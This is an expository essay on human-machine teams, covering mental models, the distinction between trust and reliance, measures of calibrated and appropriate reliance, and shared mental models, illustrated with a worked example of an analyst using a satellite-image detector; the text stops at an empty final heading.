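# Shared mental models and calibrated trust in human-machine teams

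## Human-machine teams, mental models and trust

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that work toward a common goal in different roles. Psychologists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) are interested in such teams because their performance depends heavily on when the person follows or overrules the machine, as well as on each member's skill.

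An analyst looks at satellite images and decides whether each one shows a target, such as a missile launcher. A detector, a program trained on labelled images, labels each image "target" or "no target". The analyst sees that label and makes the final decision. Over some weeks she notices patterns, perhaps that the detector does well on open desert and badly where trees cast long shadows. A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified picture of how something behaves, which the person uses to explain and predict it. The analyst's mental model of the detector is what she has come to believe about it, including gaps and errors. Trust is her attitude that the detector will help her get the images right, when she knows it might not. Reliance is her act of entering "target" because the detector marked a target.

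The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014) describes a similar team in an imagined security system for a building complex. In one version, cameras record and display images, and guards do all the watching and deciding. In the other, software analyses the images and raises alerts while the guards watch the same scene and question its conclusions. The guards might learn that the software reliably detects intrusions but mistakes dogs for people or small ground vehicles. They would then leave detection to the software but forbid it any destructive action. A general feeling that the software was "good" would not be enough for them to divide the work this way, because they would need to know which mistakes it makes.

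### Teammate or tool

The 2022 review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* defines a team as a group of individuals with differing capabilities and responsibilities who work cooperatively toward a shared goal. The analyst and the detector both assess the same image, and the answer depends on how she combines the two assessments. A magnifying glass does not fit the definition, because an analyst using one still does the whole job herself.

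Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, emphasise interdependence, meaning that each member needs the other's work to finish their own. They compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that replaces a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. A pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot and treats it as part of the plane's controls. The same pilot would likely recoil at flying with the drone, although the pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control in the belief that it will help when needed.

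By their standard the detector is a borderline case at best. They want a machine teammate to have agency (the capability and authority to act as it chooses), to communicate, to make its intent understandable, to share mental models with the person, and to be interdependent with the person. The detector is interdependent with the analyst and has little of the rest: it does not pick its images, and it has no plan to announce. Anyone who calls this pair a team is using the looser definition, with its distinct roles and common goal. (Strictly, even the goal belongs to the analyst and to the people who built the detector.)

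Some researchers reject the word "teammate" for machines. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and shut them out of the team. Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, quotes their conclusion that "robots fail as teammates". In their view, the label encourages people to treat the machine as they would a human colleague, and people react badly when it falls short.

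Shneiderman, a computer scientist, adds that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility. An analyst who thinks the detector shares the blame for a wrong call has therefore misunderstood her position. He also thinks the metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities where the machine has better ones. In his example, the designers of a rescue robot set out to turn its video into text messages for the operators, when a photo would have given them more detail, and sooner.

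There is little evidence on the other side. Lyons and colleagues report a study that asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third regarded the technology as a teammate. This finding describes how people talk about technology but doesn't show whether regarding it as a teammate helps them. They also describe a more relevant experiment with a simulated drone, in which a program replaced one member of a crew of pilot, navigator and sensor operator. Crews with the program did as well as all-human crews of novices but worse than crews with an expert, and they tended to share less information without being asked. The program ran on ACT-R, a computer simulation of human cognition, and dates from 2021 or before, so the weakness in communication may not apply to current language models.

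The questions about prediction and reliance arise however this dispute is settled. An analyst who treats the detector as an instrument must still predict which images it will get wrong and decide when to rely on it. Shneiderman's own examples raise the same problem. He writes that clinicians who read three-dimensional heart scans, with false colour to show blood flow, can be more confident in their treatment decisions. Whether that confidence is justified depends on what they know about how the colouring goes wrong. He also cites a warning by Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan that human-like robots can give people incorrect beliefs about their appropriate use, which is a problem with people's mental models.

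I think the objection does show that experience with human colleagues is a poor basis for a mental model of a machine. An analyst can safely expect a colleague who can spot a camouflaged launcher to spot an uncamouflaged one, but she can't safely expect the same of a detector.

### Mental models and situation awareness

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts his theory that the mind runs these models faster than real time and that people use the resulting expectations to decide what to do. A model has to turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the thing it represents, but it need not look like it. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that bore no structural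 resemblance to the earth, the moon or the tides. Similarly, the analyst's picture of the detector contains something like "long shadows in, false alarm out" and none of the program's mathematics.

Philip Johnson-Laird thought that people reason with such models, whereas Craik had attributed reasoning to verbal rules. Johnson-Laird's theory began independently, more than 25 years after Craik's, as an explanation of how people understand discourse, and he set it out in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. In his account, a person pictures the possibilities that the premises allow and accepts a conclusion that holds in all of them.

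The theory predicts particular mistakes because people's intuitive models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false in it. Participants in one experiment were given two premises: either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is at the window and peering into the garden; and Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most said it follows that Jane is watching television. It doesn't, because the half about Mark may be the true one, and then Jane can be kneeling by the fire without watching television. Johnson-Laird and Ragni add that nearly everyone draws such inferences with great confidence, so people get no warning that their models have left something out.

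*What are mental models?*, a short history of the theory, reports that after the 1983 book, researchers began to ask how to design artifacts and computer systems that people can easily form a model of. Donald Norman's work is part of this practical research. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* summarises his view that the models people actually hold are full of shortcuts, missing information and uncertainty. Calculator users, for instance, press the clear key many more times than they need to. They still get right answers, so they see no sign that the belief behind the habit is wrong.

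Norman also distinguished the system, the engineer's model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. For the satellite team, these are the detector, its design documents, the analyst's picture of the detector, and whatever a questionnaire or interview reveals of that picture. An experimenter has only the last of these, which is a reason for some caution about studies that claim to measure what people believe about a machine.

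Mental models change slowly. Researchers disagree about whether they change gradually or in spurts, when a new model replaces the old one. Either way, if an engineer updates the detector overnight, the analyst will still have a mental model of the old version the next morning.

This durability separates a mental model from situation awareness, a concept that Mica Endsley developed for a person's knowledge of the present moment. Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The analyst's belief that the detector mistakes long shadows for targets is part of her mental model, and she keeps it when she is away from work. She has situation awareness when she notices that the image in front of her dates from late afternoon, that the dark shape in it is probably a shadow, and that the detector is likely to mark it as a target.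 Her mental model helps her notice these things because she knows from it what to look for.

But she can have the right mental model of the detector and still follow a bad call because she missed the time stamp, which is a gap in her short-term knowledge. More training about the detector would not help, but a larger time stamp might. According to the review, some researchers claim to have identified a person's mental model when they have inferred only the state of that person's short-term knowledge.

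### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability are part of the definition because an analyst would have no need to trust a detector if it could not fail or if her decision had no consequences.

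In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. Some authors equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these ideas using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. *Trust Us*, a later paper on trust in AI, connects the two best-known definitions by treating willingness as the result of weighing one's attitude against the perceived risk. For example, the analyst may think equally well of the detector during an exercise and just before an air strike, but be willing to rely on it only during the exercise.

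Trust and reliance can each occur without the other because other factors also affect whether people use automation. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The analyst may trust the detector but never open its results for images of bare desert, which she can judge at a glance, or she may trust her own eye more. Conversely, with four hundred images left and an hour to go, she may let the detector's calls stand despite serious doubts about them. Someone who watched only her decisions would conclude that she trusts it completely.

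In an experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, a planning program proposed new routes for a drone, and people could accept or refuse them. When the experimenters showed people why the program proposed a change, compliance doubled and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. A measure of trust would therefore have been a poor guide to what these people did. The doubling is not by itself an improvement, since accepting the program's proposals more often helps only when its routes are better.

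The distinction between trust and reliance also affects how to interpret accidents. Lee and See present the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of too much trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As a case of too little trust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. By Lee and See's own definitions, though, an accident record contains evidence of reliance, from which an investigator has to infer trust. A busy crew can fail to check a ship's position even if they don't trust the equipment much.

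Trust still matters. Lee and See hold that it guides reliance especially when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. People then rely on trust where their mental model of the machine has gaps, so a better model would probably change how much they trust it and in which cases.

### Three open questions

Sharing a mental model may calibrate trust, or it may only increase it. A shared mental model is the part of team members' models that gives them the same expectations about the task and each other. Trust is calibrated when its level matches how well the machine performs. If the analyst learns how the detector works and what it expects of her images, she may follow it more where it is right and less where it is wrong, or she may follow it more everywhere because it has become familiar. Researchers who record only how much she trusts the detector cannot tell which of these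 happened.

Certainty in one's own mental model does harm because it can keep a person from discovering that the model is wrong. If the analyst is sure that shadows fool the detector, she will overrule it on shadowed images and see no point in checking. If an update has fixed the fault, she won't find out, and the team will make mistakes that the detector could have corrected.

People may be able to rely on a few simple cues, observable signs of something they cannot see directly, instead of a full mental model. For its security system, the National Research Council suggests that guards might give the software more authority to act when its confidence in an identification passes a threshold, provided the software can report that confidence accurately. The analyst could similarly rely on the detector's confidence and the length of the shadows, and ignore everything else she knows about the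 detector. This would save her a good deal of effort, but how many targets she would miss, compared with a colleague who tries to understand the whole detector, depends on how closely those two cues track its errors.

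## What makes trust calibrated

A person can rely on a machine too much or too little. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse happens when people rely on automation inappropriately because they have unknowingly violated a critical assumption behind it. Lee and See mention Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. Disuse happens when people reject what the automation can do for them, as the paper-mill operators did.

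Both words refer to people's behaviour, which Lee and See trace partly to trust that does not match the automation's capabilities. They describe the match in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A person's trust in automation is calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

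Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an analyst's trust in a detector barely differs between images it handles very well and images it handles badly, her trust has low resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and times. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode of the machine separately, such as a detector's searches for vehicles and for buildings. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, including when the situation changes. With low temporal specificity, trust reflects only long-term changes. Specific trust can still have poor resolution. For example, an analyst may judge the two searches separately but trust them almost equally, although one works far better than the other.

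Suppose an analyst has 100 images, 50 clear and 50 cloudy. On her own she is right on 80% of each kind. The detector is right on 90% of the clear images and 60% of the cloudy ones. If she always follows it, she gets 45 clear and 30 cloudy images right, or 75 in all. If she never follows it, she gets 80. If she follows it only on clear images, she gets 45 clear and 40 cloudy images right, or 85 in all.

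Now suppose she expects the detector to be right 75% of the time on every image. This matches its average accuracy, so her trust is calibrated on average, but it has no resolution. Since she is right 80% of the time herself, she has no reason to follow the detector on any image, and her accuracy stays at 80%. If she underestimated her own accuracy, she might always follow the detector and be right 75% of the time. She can't reach 85% either way, because she expects the same accuracy on every image and so can't pick out the ones on which the detector is better than she is.

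An analyst with worse calibration can do better than this. If she expects 95% on clear images and 70% on cloudy ones, she overtrusts the detector on both, but she still follows it only on the clear ones and gets 85. Her error begins to cost her images when it crosses her own accuracy. If she expected 85% on cloudy images, she would follow the detector there too and fall back to 75. (This holds for a plain choice between two answers. If she also had to decide how long to check each image, smaller errors could matter.)

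People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See report several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while others' trust changed relatively little.

### What a trust questionnaire can show

Calibration depends on how well trust matches performance, but a trust questionnaire measures only trust. Suppose a training course raises the analyst's rating of the detector from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. That same one-point rise could reflect a change from expecting the detector to be right 60% of the time to expecting 75%, which is closer to its actual accuracy, or a change from 75% to 90%, which is further from it.

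A researcher can ask a person using an image detector what percentage of the time she expects it to be right, then compare her answer with the detector's record. A single percentage doesn't measure resolution, which is how closely her trust follows differences in the detector's reliability, so the researcher would have to ask about clear and cloudy images separately.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that directly assessing calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance. The study did not measure performance, so it asked users to judge whether their trust matched it. An analyst who has never noticed that clouds affect the detector could sincerely but wrongly answer "yes".

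General measures of trust can also mislead. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. An employer who used the questionnaire to screen out careless operators would have removed the people who were better at detecting these failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs further investigation. More recently, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that people's trust may not predict whether they detect automation failures, and may not change to match changes in an aid's reliability.

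Researchers can instead look at which advice people accept. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, the researchers measured trust with a nine-item questionnaire and calculated calibration from participants' behaviour. They converted the proportions of good and bad advice that each participant accepted to standard scores, then subtracted the score for bad advice from the score for good advice. The result is d-prime, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often scores zero, however much they trust the machine. In Lee and See's terms, d-prime is closer to resolution than to calibration, since a person can tell good advice from bad well and still accept too much advice overall.

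In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) looked for associations between the calibration of people's trust and their performance on a task with automated help. Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee better performance. In the example above, the analyst whose trust is right on average gets 80 images right, as many as she would without a detector, while the analyst who overtrusts it on both kinds of image gets 85. Any association will therefore depend on whether the researchers measure the average level of trust or its resolution.

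### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Many researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the machine's advice where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. They imagine an AI giving identical advice on two loan applications with identical details. One borrower defaults and the other repays. By the outcome-graded standard, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told the applications apart beforehand.

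They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate when a person follows the machine where it is expected to do better than the person would, and not otherwise. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong. Over-reliance then means relying on the machine where one's own judgement is more likely to be right.

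The outcome standard can also lead to the wrong remedy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that many teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, yet researchers often attribute most of the loss in the same experiments to people accepting wrong advice. Suppose a detector gets 90 of 100 images right. An analyst rejects 6 of its 90 right answers and accepts 9 of its 10 wrong ones, so she scores 85. Counted by outcome, her main fault is over-reliance, which caused 9 of her 15 errors. But she would have scored 90 by following the detector every time, and if she responded to that count by trusting it less, she could easily do worse.

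Relying on an AI in a way that looks good when judged by outcome doesn't guarantee good work. Fok and Weld describe Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but they can always tell when it is right. Both accept its right answers and solve the rest themselves, so their reliance is nearly perfect by outcome. Yet Avery can expect to get 82% right and Blake only 55%.

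The strategy standard is also hard to apply, because what a person should expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A person may know only how often the machine has been right, in which case the team cannot beat its better member. They may also know something about the case at hand, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to fail. Or they may know that the machine rarely raises a false alarm, and scrutinise only its negative answers. The analyst is therefore right never to follow the detector if she knows only its 75% average, but never following it becomes under-reliance once she knows about the clouds. A researcher who grades her strategy has to decide which of these facts the analyst could have known. Even a person who follows the strategy faithfully may lower the team's performance if they misjudge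 their own accuracy relative to the machine's.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Counts of accepted and rejected advice can also mislead because a person may agree with a machine without having used it. For example, suppose that the analyst and the detector make their mistakes independently, and that only cloud helps her tell which of them is right. They will then both be right on 60 of the 100 images, both be wrong on 5, and disagree on 35. Of those 35 images, 13 are clear and 22 are cloudy. The detector is right on 9 of those 13 and 6 of those 22.

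An analyst who has switched the detector off will still agree with 60 of its 75 correct answers and disagree with 20 of its 25 wrong ones. A researcher who sees only her final answers would conclude that she accepts 80% of the detector's correct advice and rejects 80% of its wrong advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a remedy that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The person answers first, then sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researcher excludes cases where the person's first answer and the machine's advice were both right or both wrong, and calculates two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the machine's answer when the person was initially wrong and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were initially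 right and the machine was wrong. The analyst with the detector switched off scores 0% on AI reliance and 100% on self-reliance, which makes her neglect of the detector obvious.

A single combined score would hide this. Someone who always follows the detector gets 100% and 0%, and the two people need opposite advice. But both rates still depend on outcomes. An analyst who follows the detector only on clear images switches in 9 of the 15 cases where she should have and holds firm in 16 of the 20 where she should have. She scores 60% and 80%, and the shortfall isn't her fault, because no one could do better by looking at the clouds.

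### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues measure reliance by what it costs. They treat the person's own answer and the machine's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The level of reliance, γ, is the probability that the person's final answer *a* is the machine's, given that the two recommendations differ:

γ = Pr[a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ]

Here yᴬᴵ is the machine's recommendation and yᴴ is the person's own. Cases where the two agree don't count, because there is no way to tell whom the person followed. The person over-relies if γ is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker in the same position, and under-relies if it is lower.

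The measure then compares four expected scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the person and always following the machine.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and each time picks whichever is more likely to be right.
- Rᵐ is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person does, but chooses the best cases in which to do so.
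- B is the real person's score.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that the pair can gain by working together, and it serves as the unit for both losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 85, so Δ is 5 images. A loss of 1 means the analyst has missed all of the improvement the detector could have provided.

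| What the analyst does on the 35 disagreements | Images right out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the detector | 80 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 75 | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Follows it on the 13 clear images | 85 | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it on 13 images picked at random | 78.1 | 37% | 63% | 0 | 1.37 |
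| Follows it on 20 images picked at random | 77.1 | 57% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The analyst who picks 13 images at random follows the detector exactly as often as she should, but does worse than if she had ignored it. Measuring only how often she follows the detector would not reveal this problem.

The two losses measure behaviour and do not always identify its cause. The analyst who expects 75% everywhere never follows the detector, so her whole loss counts as reliance loss. But the cause is that she can't tell the images apart, and if she followed the detector more often, at random, her score would drop from 80 to 78.1. Guo and colleagues concede that, in practice, steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

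Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from 2019 to 2021 on machine-learning systems. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't improve results, which Bansal and colleagues blamed on over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirm that people followed the AI more often than was best, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI's answer is better than one's own, so lowering people's general trust would have recovered little of it.

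The size of that loss is less certain than its direction. When every case is unique, as a page of text is, a researcher can't observe how often the machine is right on cases like it. For their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the recorded data as the whole truth, which gives an upper bound on the benchmark. This comes very close to grading by outcome again. With the satellite images, the benchmark would be to resolve all 35 disagreements correctly and score 95, and an analyst who makes perfect use of the clouds would seem to fall ten images short. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held.

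The other reanalyses concern the design of experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no way of presenting the advice could have made the team much better than the AI alone. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

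### How researchers measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published from 2018 through 2025 that tested people's decisions with AI advice and used an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten grade final decisions by whether the advice was right, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classify the AI's influence on a decision as beneficial or detrimental. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, is the accuracy of the final decision, which does not show whether good reliance produced it. Eight studies report how often people agree with the AI, and eight report how often they switch to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

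These numbers probably make the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. They conclude that researchers have not settled on common measures, and that many still confuse appropriate reliance with reliance in general. They also find that researchers pay more attention to over-reliance, which 13 of the 22 studies measure separately, than to under-reliance, which 8 measure separately.

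Twenty of the studies ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, because the newer measures require it. But answering first may change how people rely on the AI, as the re-arrest predictions suggest. An analyst who sees the detector's label together with the image may rely on the label less well than participants in these experiments did.

Most participants were also unlike her. Twenty studies used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise. Seven simulated the AI. Few studies followed people long enough to see whether their reliance kept up with changes in the system, so there is little evidence on what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

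These measures fit a narrow kind of task, in which the machine gives one answer, the person accepts or rejects it, and the right answer is known. Guo and colleagues say their framework may not suit numerical answers, where the person can choose a value between their own and the machine's. Raees and Papangelis say that generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer, may need different measures, and that researchers have barely begun to look for them. If the analyst asks a language model to describe an image, then keeps two of its sentences, rewrites one and deletes another, none of the rates or losses above measures how much she relied on it.

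## What a person and a machine can share

Measures of reliance show what a person does with a machine's advice, but not what the person believes about the machine. Researchers who study human teams have worked on measuring such beliefs since the 1990s. They assume that people who expect the same things of a task and of one another can coordinate without talking everything through.

In 1993, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that each team member may hold as many as four mental models, which *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* summarises. For the analyst with the satellite-image detector, they would contain roughly this:

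- The task model covers the task, its procedures and its possible outcomes. She knows what a launcher looks like from above and what happens after she enters "target".
- The equipment model covers the technical systems and how they work, such as the satellite's camera and the software that displays its images.
- The team model covers what her teammates are like. She expects the detector to do well on open desert and badly on long shadows.
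- The team interaction model covers roles and communication. The detector labels every image before she decides, she has the last word, and she can't ask it for a reason.

If the detector is a tool, her belief about shadows belongs in the equipment model. Later researchers often reduce the four models to a task model and a team model, but her belief is the same whichever model they assign it to.

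The detector's training linked certain patterns to the label "target", which can loosely be called a task model. But according to the review, an AI built for a single task generally has nothing like a team model, because it makes no inferences about the people who use it. The detector gives an image the same label whether an expert or a trainee is using it.

### Agreeing and being right

*Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) describes several ways to score what a team knows and illustrates them with a quiz for a pilot and a navigator. A shorter quiz, for an analyst and the engineer who maintains the detector, shows how the scores can differ. Questions 1 to 3 concern the analyst's role, and questions 4 and 5 the engineer's. Two teams answer as follows.

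| Question | Right answer | Team 1 analyst | Team 1 engineer | Team 2 analyst | Team 2 engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How does netting change a launcher's outline? | A | B | B | A | B |
| 2. How old may an image be? | C | A | A | C | C |
| 3. Who must confirm a target? | B | C | C | B | A |
| 4. Where do the training images come from? | A | C | C | C | A |
| 5. How does cloud affect the detector? | B | A | A | B | B |

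The members of Team 1 agree on every question and get every question wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Questions that both members answer alike | 100% | 40% |
| Accuracy | Questions each member gets right, averaged | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy about one's own role ("heterogeneous accuracy") | The same, for each member's own questions | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy about others' roles ("interpositional accuracy") | The same, for the other member's questions | 0% | 42% |
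| Distribution of knowledge | Questions at least one member gets right | 0% | 100% |

Later authors add perceived mutual understanding, which is how far team members believe that they agree. The quiz can't measure this, so a researcher has to ask them. The members of Team 1 might say that they understand each other perfectly, and they would be right. (The crew of the *Royal Majesty* similarly went along with a faulty navigation system for a day.)

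Team 2's members agree less but together know far more because they have specialised, which is usually the reason for having a team. Cooke and colleagues observe that a nurse cannot understand everything a surgeon knows and does not need to. This distribution of knowledge also makes Team 2 vulnerable, because nobody knows where the training images come from if the engineer is away.

Similar mental models are enough when any convention will work as long as everyone follows it, as in the review's example of passing on the right in a hallway. Team members also need accurate models when there is a right answer, as with a plane's flight characteristics. Similarity and accuracy are connected, because two members who answer every such question correctly must also agree. Successful teams may therefore score high on similarity partly because their members know the facts.

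### Evidence from human teams

Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams in the field. According to the review, teams performed better when their members had more similar models of the task or of how the team worked, and when their task models were more accurate.

Accounts differ on what Mathieu and colleagues (2000) found in another well-known study, which used simulated air combat. The review cites it as evidence that similarity helps in both teamwork and taskwork models, but Cooke and colleagues report that the relationship held only for teamwork. Their account is probably safer, because Salas and Cannon-Bowers co-wrote both it and the original study.

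Some researchers have measured how well team members know each other's point of view. Jenkins and Rentsch (1995) asked people to rate how important things were to a teammate, then compared the answers with the teammate's own ratings. Cooke and colleagues report that this kind of accuracy predicted a team's effectiveness better than similarity did. *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge* likewise found that high-performing teams knew more about the task from their teammates' perspectives. Of the results on human teams, these are the closest to the analyst's situation, because she has to predict what the detector will do.

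Some results don't fit this pattern. The review mentions a study in which accuracy had only a marginally significant effect. Walsh and colleagues (1988) found that teams did better when their members' combined knowledge covered less of the subject, which surprised Cooke and colleagues. A 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, which pools the results of many studies, can't settle whether accuracy matters more than similarity, because it excludes studies that measured accuracy without comparing teammates' models with each other.

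Most of this evidence is correlational, so good teams may come to think alike because they have worked well together. Training experiments help with this problem. In *Measuring Team Knowledge* (2003), a later paper with the same main title, Cooke, Salas and Kiekel found that teams with full cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs, gained more knowledge of the task and the team than untrained controls. The 2000 paper also cites training experiments that support a link between knowing other members' roles and team performance.

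These studies measured performance, effectiveness and coordination, but not whether a person's trust in a machine matched the machine's performance. Human teams may also benefit in ways that the analyst and the detector cannot. A navigator who knows what the pilot will need can pass it on before the pilot asks, whereas the detector only produces its label. Minionis and colleagues (1995) found that teams whose members had similar knowledge performed better on tasks that required them to depend on each other and integrate their actions. The analyst's task requires much less of this.

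### When one partner is software

In 2010, Jonker and colleagues proposed a definition that applies equally to people and programs, under which two mental models are shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions. The definition does not depend on how either model works internally. The answers can be whole sentences, provided there is a sound way to test whether two of them are equivalent. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* explains that Jonker and colleagues leave out accuracy because measuring it does not necessarily involve comparing teammates.

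Under this definition, the analyst and the detector can share little. Both can detect targets in an image, but only the analyst can identify the images on which the detector fails. More agreement about targets may even be harmful. If the analyst had learned her job by studying the detector's labels, she would probably repeat its mistakes about shadows. The pair would score high on similarity, but nobody would correct those mistakes.

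The review draws a related conclusion from the inflexibility of machines. Two people can adjust to each other until their expectations match, but when designers have fixed an AI's behaviour, the person has to adopt the correct expectations. Accuracy is therefore the important measure of the analyst's beliefs about the detector.

Scheutz and colleagues (2017) designed a framework to supply the machine's half of a shared mental model. In it, a robot explicitly represents its teammates' goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs. The robot would also monitor heart rate to estimate how busy a person is and anticipate who needs help. The review criticizes this approach for treating a shared mental model as something one robot can possess. The framework has no way to compare the robot's representation of a person's knowledge with what the person actually knows, so a robot could represent its partner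 as aware of a blocked corridor when she is not.

Gervits and colleagues (2020) implemented the framework across several robots, which shared mental models with each other, and tested it in a virtual task with people. They compared robots with and without the framework, but did not elicit the people's mental models and left measuring human-robot sharing to future work. They claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in human-agent teams, but their result suggests only that people can benefit from working with robots that pool their information. Hanna and Richards (2018) paired people with a virtual agent, but relied on the people's own ratings of how much understanding they shared. As of 2022, the review had identified no study that measured the mental models of both the human and the AI members of a team.

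Newer AI agents, which work on a project over days and read its files, can represent much more than the detector can. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026, Microsoft Research) distinguishes human mental models from the representations that a machine maintains, and both from the observable compatibility of what people and machines do. It avoids claiming that these newer agents understand their work as a person does.

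Team members' mental models can diverge even when everyone has the same information. Lindley and colleagues describe a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an agent writes the analysis code, and a statistician reviews the result. Suppose the researchers drop the hypothesis over lunch but leave the old plan in the project folder. The agent can retrieve the plan and follow it exactly, even though it no longer reflects what the team intends to do.

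Lindley and colleagues propose a framework for keeping human-machine teams coordinated, based partly on three practical cases, but have not yet tested it prospectively. Some of the research they cite suggests that giving agents more documents won't solve the coordination problem. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success. Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that language models produced fewer "grounding acts" than people, meaning the acknowledgements and clarifying questions speakers use to check that they understand each other. Research from 2025 and 2026 still describes models that fail to ask for clarification, or that clear up an ambiguous phrase but miss a deeper disagreement about the task.

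Their distinction also applies to simpler machines. The analyst's belief that shadows cause the detector's false alarms needs no counterpart inside the detector. Her work complements the detector's if she overrules its false alarms on shadowed images. A researcher can check this by comparing the analyst's expectations with the detector's behavior, without deciding whether the detector has a mental model.

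### Measuring what a person expects of an AI

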